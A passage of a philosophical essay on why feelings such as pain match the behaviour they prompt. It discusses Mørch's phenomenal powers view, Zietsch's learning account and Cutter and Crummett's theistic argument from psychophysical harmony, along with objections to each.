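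Even if feelings could cause behaviour, other inner qualities might have filled the same roles. The particles in the brain of an invert, a being with these other qualities, would attract and repel one another as ours do, so the invert would behave as we do. Feelings would cause the behaviour in both cases. In a passage that Cutter and Crummett quote, Pautz asks why we should have won this "experiential lottery".

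A panpsychist could answer that if rocks and electrons have experiences, most experiences in the universe probably match nothing that their owners do, and it is less surprising that a few match by luck. But this makes it unsurprising only that some match somewhere. As far as we can tell, the experiences of people and many other animals match their behaviour very generally. It would still be odd if that were luck, just as it would be odd if every lottery ticket sold in one shop won.

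### Maya's first pain

Mørch agrees with Corabi and Robinson that ordinary versions of all these theories leave the match unexplained. She thinks James's argument supports the more specific phenomenal powers view, on which a feeling produces its effects because of how it feels. On this view, pain feels bad and so makes a creature try to avoid it, unless another motive interferes, as when someone cleans a wound. The view also implies that nothing could attract us by feeling the way pain does, whereas a red light could have meant "go".

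Her main argument is a thought experiment. Maya was born unable to feel pain and has grown up so isolated that she doesn't know people avoid it. Doctors cure her, and then she steps on a nail. Mørch thinks Maya could tell from this one experience that the feeling will make anyone who has it try to get rid of it. By contrast, nobody could tell from lifting one heavy object how fast heavy objects fall.

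If so, selection can explain why harmful things came to hurt, as Spencer supposed. Mørch claims two advantages over theories that simply add a law or an identity linking pain with avoidance. Her view needs only one principle to cover pain, pleasure and perhaps emotions, instead of a separate assumption for each. It also leaves no further question about why pain leads to avoidance, because anyone who has felt pain knows the answer.

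Mørch thinks her view is in some tension with physicalism, because if the feel of pain reveals its effects in a way that no physical property does, physics may not be able to describe everything about pain. She suggests combining the view with the Russellian idea that experience is the inner nature of physical things. Swapping the inner qualities would then change what matter does, so an invert who behaved as we do would be impossible.

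People with pain asymbolia, who feel pain but don't mind it, seem to be a counterexample. Mørch replies that ordinary pain has two felt parts, a sensation and an unpleasantness, and that these patients have lost the unpleasantness. This seems fair only if we can recognise unpleasantness by how it feels. If we recognised it by whether people avoided it, Mørch's view would be true by definition and would explain nothing.

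Zietsch (2024), in *Resolving the evolutionary paradox of consciousness*, raises several further objections. Maya's example involves a nail through the foot, so we may be recoiling from the injury rather than the feeling. We have also spent our lives connecting pain with damage and can't set that aside to imagine a first pain. Mørch's answer to this kind of worry is that we can easily imagine other familiar connections failing, such as an object moving another without touching it. But she allows that we can also imagine pain without avoidance if we don't assume that pain works through how it feels. That makes the thought experiment less impressive, because its result seems to depend largely on that assumption.

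Zietsch also reports that he often bites the inside of his cheek because he likes the pain, and stops liking it only when he is about to do damage. Mørch would say that some accompanying pleasure explains this, but Zietsch insists he notices none. Perhaps the sensation is sharp without being unpleasant, in which case it is no more a counterexample than asymbolia is.

Zietsch's best objection is that the brain activity that goes with pain and the activity that starts an escape are in different places, connected by nerves. A sufficiently skilled surgeon could presumably reconnect those nerves so that the same pain made the patient reach for more of whatever caused it. Mørch has to say that this is impossible, and Zietsch sees no reason to believe her. Even if the operation were done, it might not settle the dispute. If the patient asked for more and said that it felt wonderful, the pain might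 be unchanged and only the patient's words and actions different, or the patient might now be feeling pleasure.

Cutter and Crummett accept that it is difficult to imagine pain that doesn't make us want it to stop, but they find it easy to imagine pain having the wrong physical effects, such as putting out a candle on the other side of the world. Mørch concedes that trying to avoid something is not the same as avoiding it, and suggests that selection would favour creatures whose attempts usually succeed. That would work if animals inherited different connections between trying and moving. If a basic law of nature fixed the connection, selection could not improve it, just as it could not reverse the laws of interactionism.

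Pain alone may also not be enough to make someone try to escape it. Wright (2023), in *Phenomenal Powers or a Power of the Self?*, defends James but argues that Mørch's account is unsatisfactory unless the self, as well as the pain, has causal powers. This idea has some appeal, since the person, not the pain, tries to get away. But we would then also have to explain how the self fits into the physical world.

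### Learning that pain is bad

Zietsch rejects Mørch's view and concludes that no theory of mind allows natural selection to explain the match, which he calls the "evolutionary paradox of consciousness". He adds that the match goes beyond good and bad feelings. Anyone can order musical notes from low to high by how they sound, but most people can't order colours by wavelength from how they look. This difference seems useful, because deep sounds tend to come from large and possibly dangerous things, whereas the wavelength of light has no such meaning.

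His solution is that each of us learns the match. On this account, the sensation that accompanies a burn has no value at first. In early life it repeatedly occurs with bodily damage, which the brain already treats as something to avoid, so the brain comes to interpret the sensation itself as bad, much as an animal learns to avoid a red light when a trainer pairs the light with shocks. Feelings that go with both good and bad events, such as surprise, have no settled value, and colours usually have none. We might learn the order of musical notes in the same way, by hearing them from larger and smaller things and by changing the pitch of our own voices.

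Zietsch supports this by asking readers to press a fingernail into their palm until it hurts a little, then imagine the same sensation in an eyeball. That would be horrible, so he thinks much of the unpleasantness comes from how we interpret the sensation.

Zietsch's account roughly reverses the feedback account, in which a bad feeling teaches an animal that an act was harmful. He proposes that the harm teaches the animal that the feeling is bad. Natural selection would have favoured the ability to learn and the unfelt reactions to damage that start the learning, but not the badness of pain. Feelings would still have some influence, since the animal comes to avoid them, and Zietsch accepts that his account is incompatible with epiphenomenalism.

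The proposal avoids having to explain each pairing separately, and it rightly allows that context and experience change how bad a sensation feels. It seems less plausible for pains that people first feel as adults. Someone passing a first gallstone doesn't need to learn that it is unpleasant. Zietsch could say that the pain resembles earlier ones, but the first of those presumably hurt too. Newborn babies grimace at bitter tastes and cry when a nurse pricks their heels, before they have had much chance to pair these sensations with anything, though we can't be sure from their behaviour what they feel.

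Zietsch holds that a sensation feels unpleasant because we interpret it as bad. This interpretation is an unconscious process that leads to avoidance. The larger problem is that we can still ask why this process makes the whole experience feel worse and not better. An invert could learn in the same way and withdraw from the same things, while each lesson made the sensation more pleasant. If Zietsch says that unpleasantness is identical to this interpretation, he has adopted an identity like the physicalist's, and physicalists could have used theirs without appealing to learning.

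### Psychophysical harmony

Cutter and Crummett draw a much larger conclusion from the match. They call it one instance of psychophysical harmony, meaning that conscious states fit physical states, and one another, in ways that seem extremely lucky. Pain gives us a reason to avoid something, and we do avoid it. Someone catching a ball curves their hands to fit something round and experiences something round, rather than a triangle or random static. When we say that an experience is awful, it usually is. In the inverted world we would "cower from pleasurable experiences" and happily hurt the people we love.

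They argue that this harmony is evidence for God, who would have reason to want a world in which conscious creatures can act sensibly on what they feel. They use deliberately artificial numbers to show how much this evidence could change someone's view. If harmony is 50 times as likely with God as without, someone who began by thinking atheism ten times as likely as theism should end up thinking theism five times as likely as atheism.

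The argument doesn't depend on physicalism being false, but physicalism weakens it. If pain is necessarily a certain brain state, even God could not have made it anything else. Suppose that the person in the example is 80 per cent confident that physicalism would be true even if God existed. There is then only a 20 per cent chance that harmony favours theism by a factor of 50, and otherwise it doesn't favour theism at all. The overall factor is about 11, which leaves theism and atheism roughly level. Cutter and Crummett compare this with finding huge boulders arranged in a neat circle on an island. Someone who had doubted that people could move such boulders should now suspect that somebody moved them.

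Their opponents can deny that anything is really good or bad, in which case no feeling can fit or fail to fit an action. They can also argue that pain is bad only because we dislike it, so the fit between its badness and our behaviour is no surprise. Cutter and Crummett answer that if the dislike is a feeling, we can still ask why that feeling goes with avoidance. If it is only a tendency to move away, they say, then a mind without a body could have the experiences of a torture victim and not be badly off, which they find incredible. This second answer is strong against the view that pain's badness consists in behaviour, but it relies on an intuition about bodiless minds that some physicalists will not share.

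*A Comprehensive Critique of the Argument from Psychophysical Harmony* (2023), a blog post, adds two objections to the theistic conclusion. The first is that the argument understates the evidence by citing a general fact and leaving out more specific ones that count against theism. For example, pain goes with avoidance, but it also torments dying patients who can do nothing about it. If facts about suffering were 100 times more likely without God, they would turn odds of five to one for theism into twenty to one against. The second is a "revenge" problem, that the theistic explanation needs a harmony of its own, because wanting something good would have to lead God to create it rather than prevent it. Pautz, who has no solution that satisfies him, also doubts that the evidence would favour this God over one who loved cheese or suffering.

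The philosopher Bradford Saad has suggested an alternative to both luck and design, a basic law of nature by which an experience causes whatever response is most appropriate to it. Cutter and Crummett have no serious objection to this, but they say that a universe with laws aimed at good outcomes would be very different from the purposeless one that most atheists believe in.

All of this is compatible with the ordinary biological explanation of why burns hurt. Cutter and Crummett accept that if pain leads to avoidance, it makes evolutionary sense for harmful things to cause pain. They say only that biologists have to take the connection between pain and avoidance as given, just as they do with chemistry when explaining how haemoglobin evolved.
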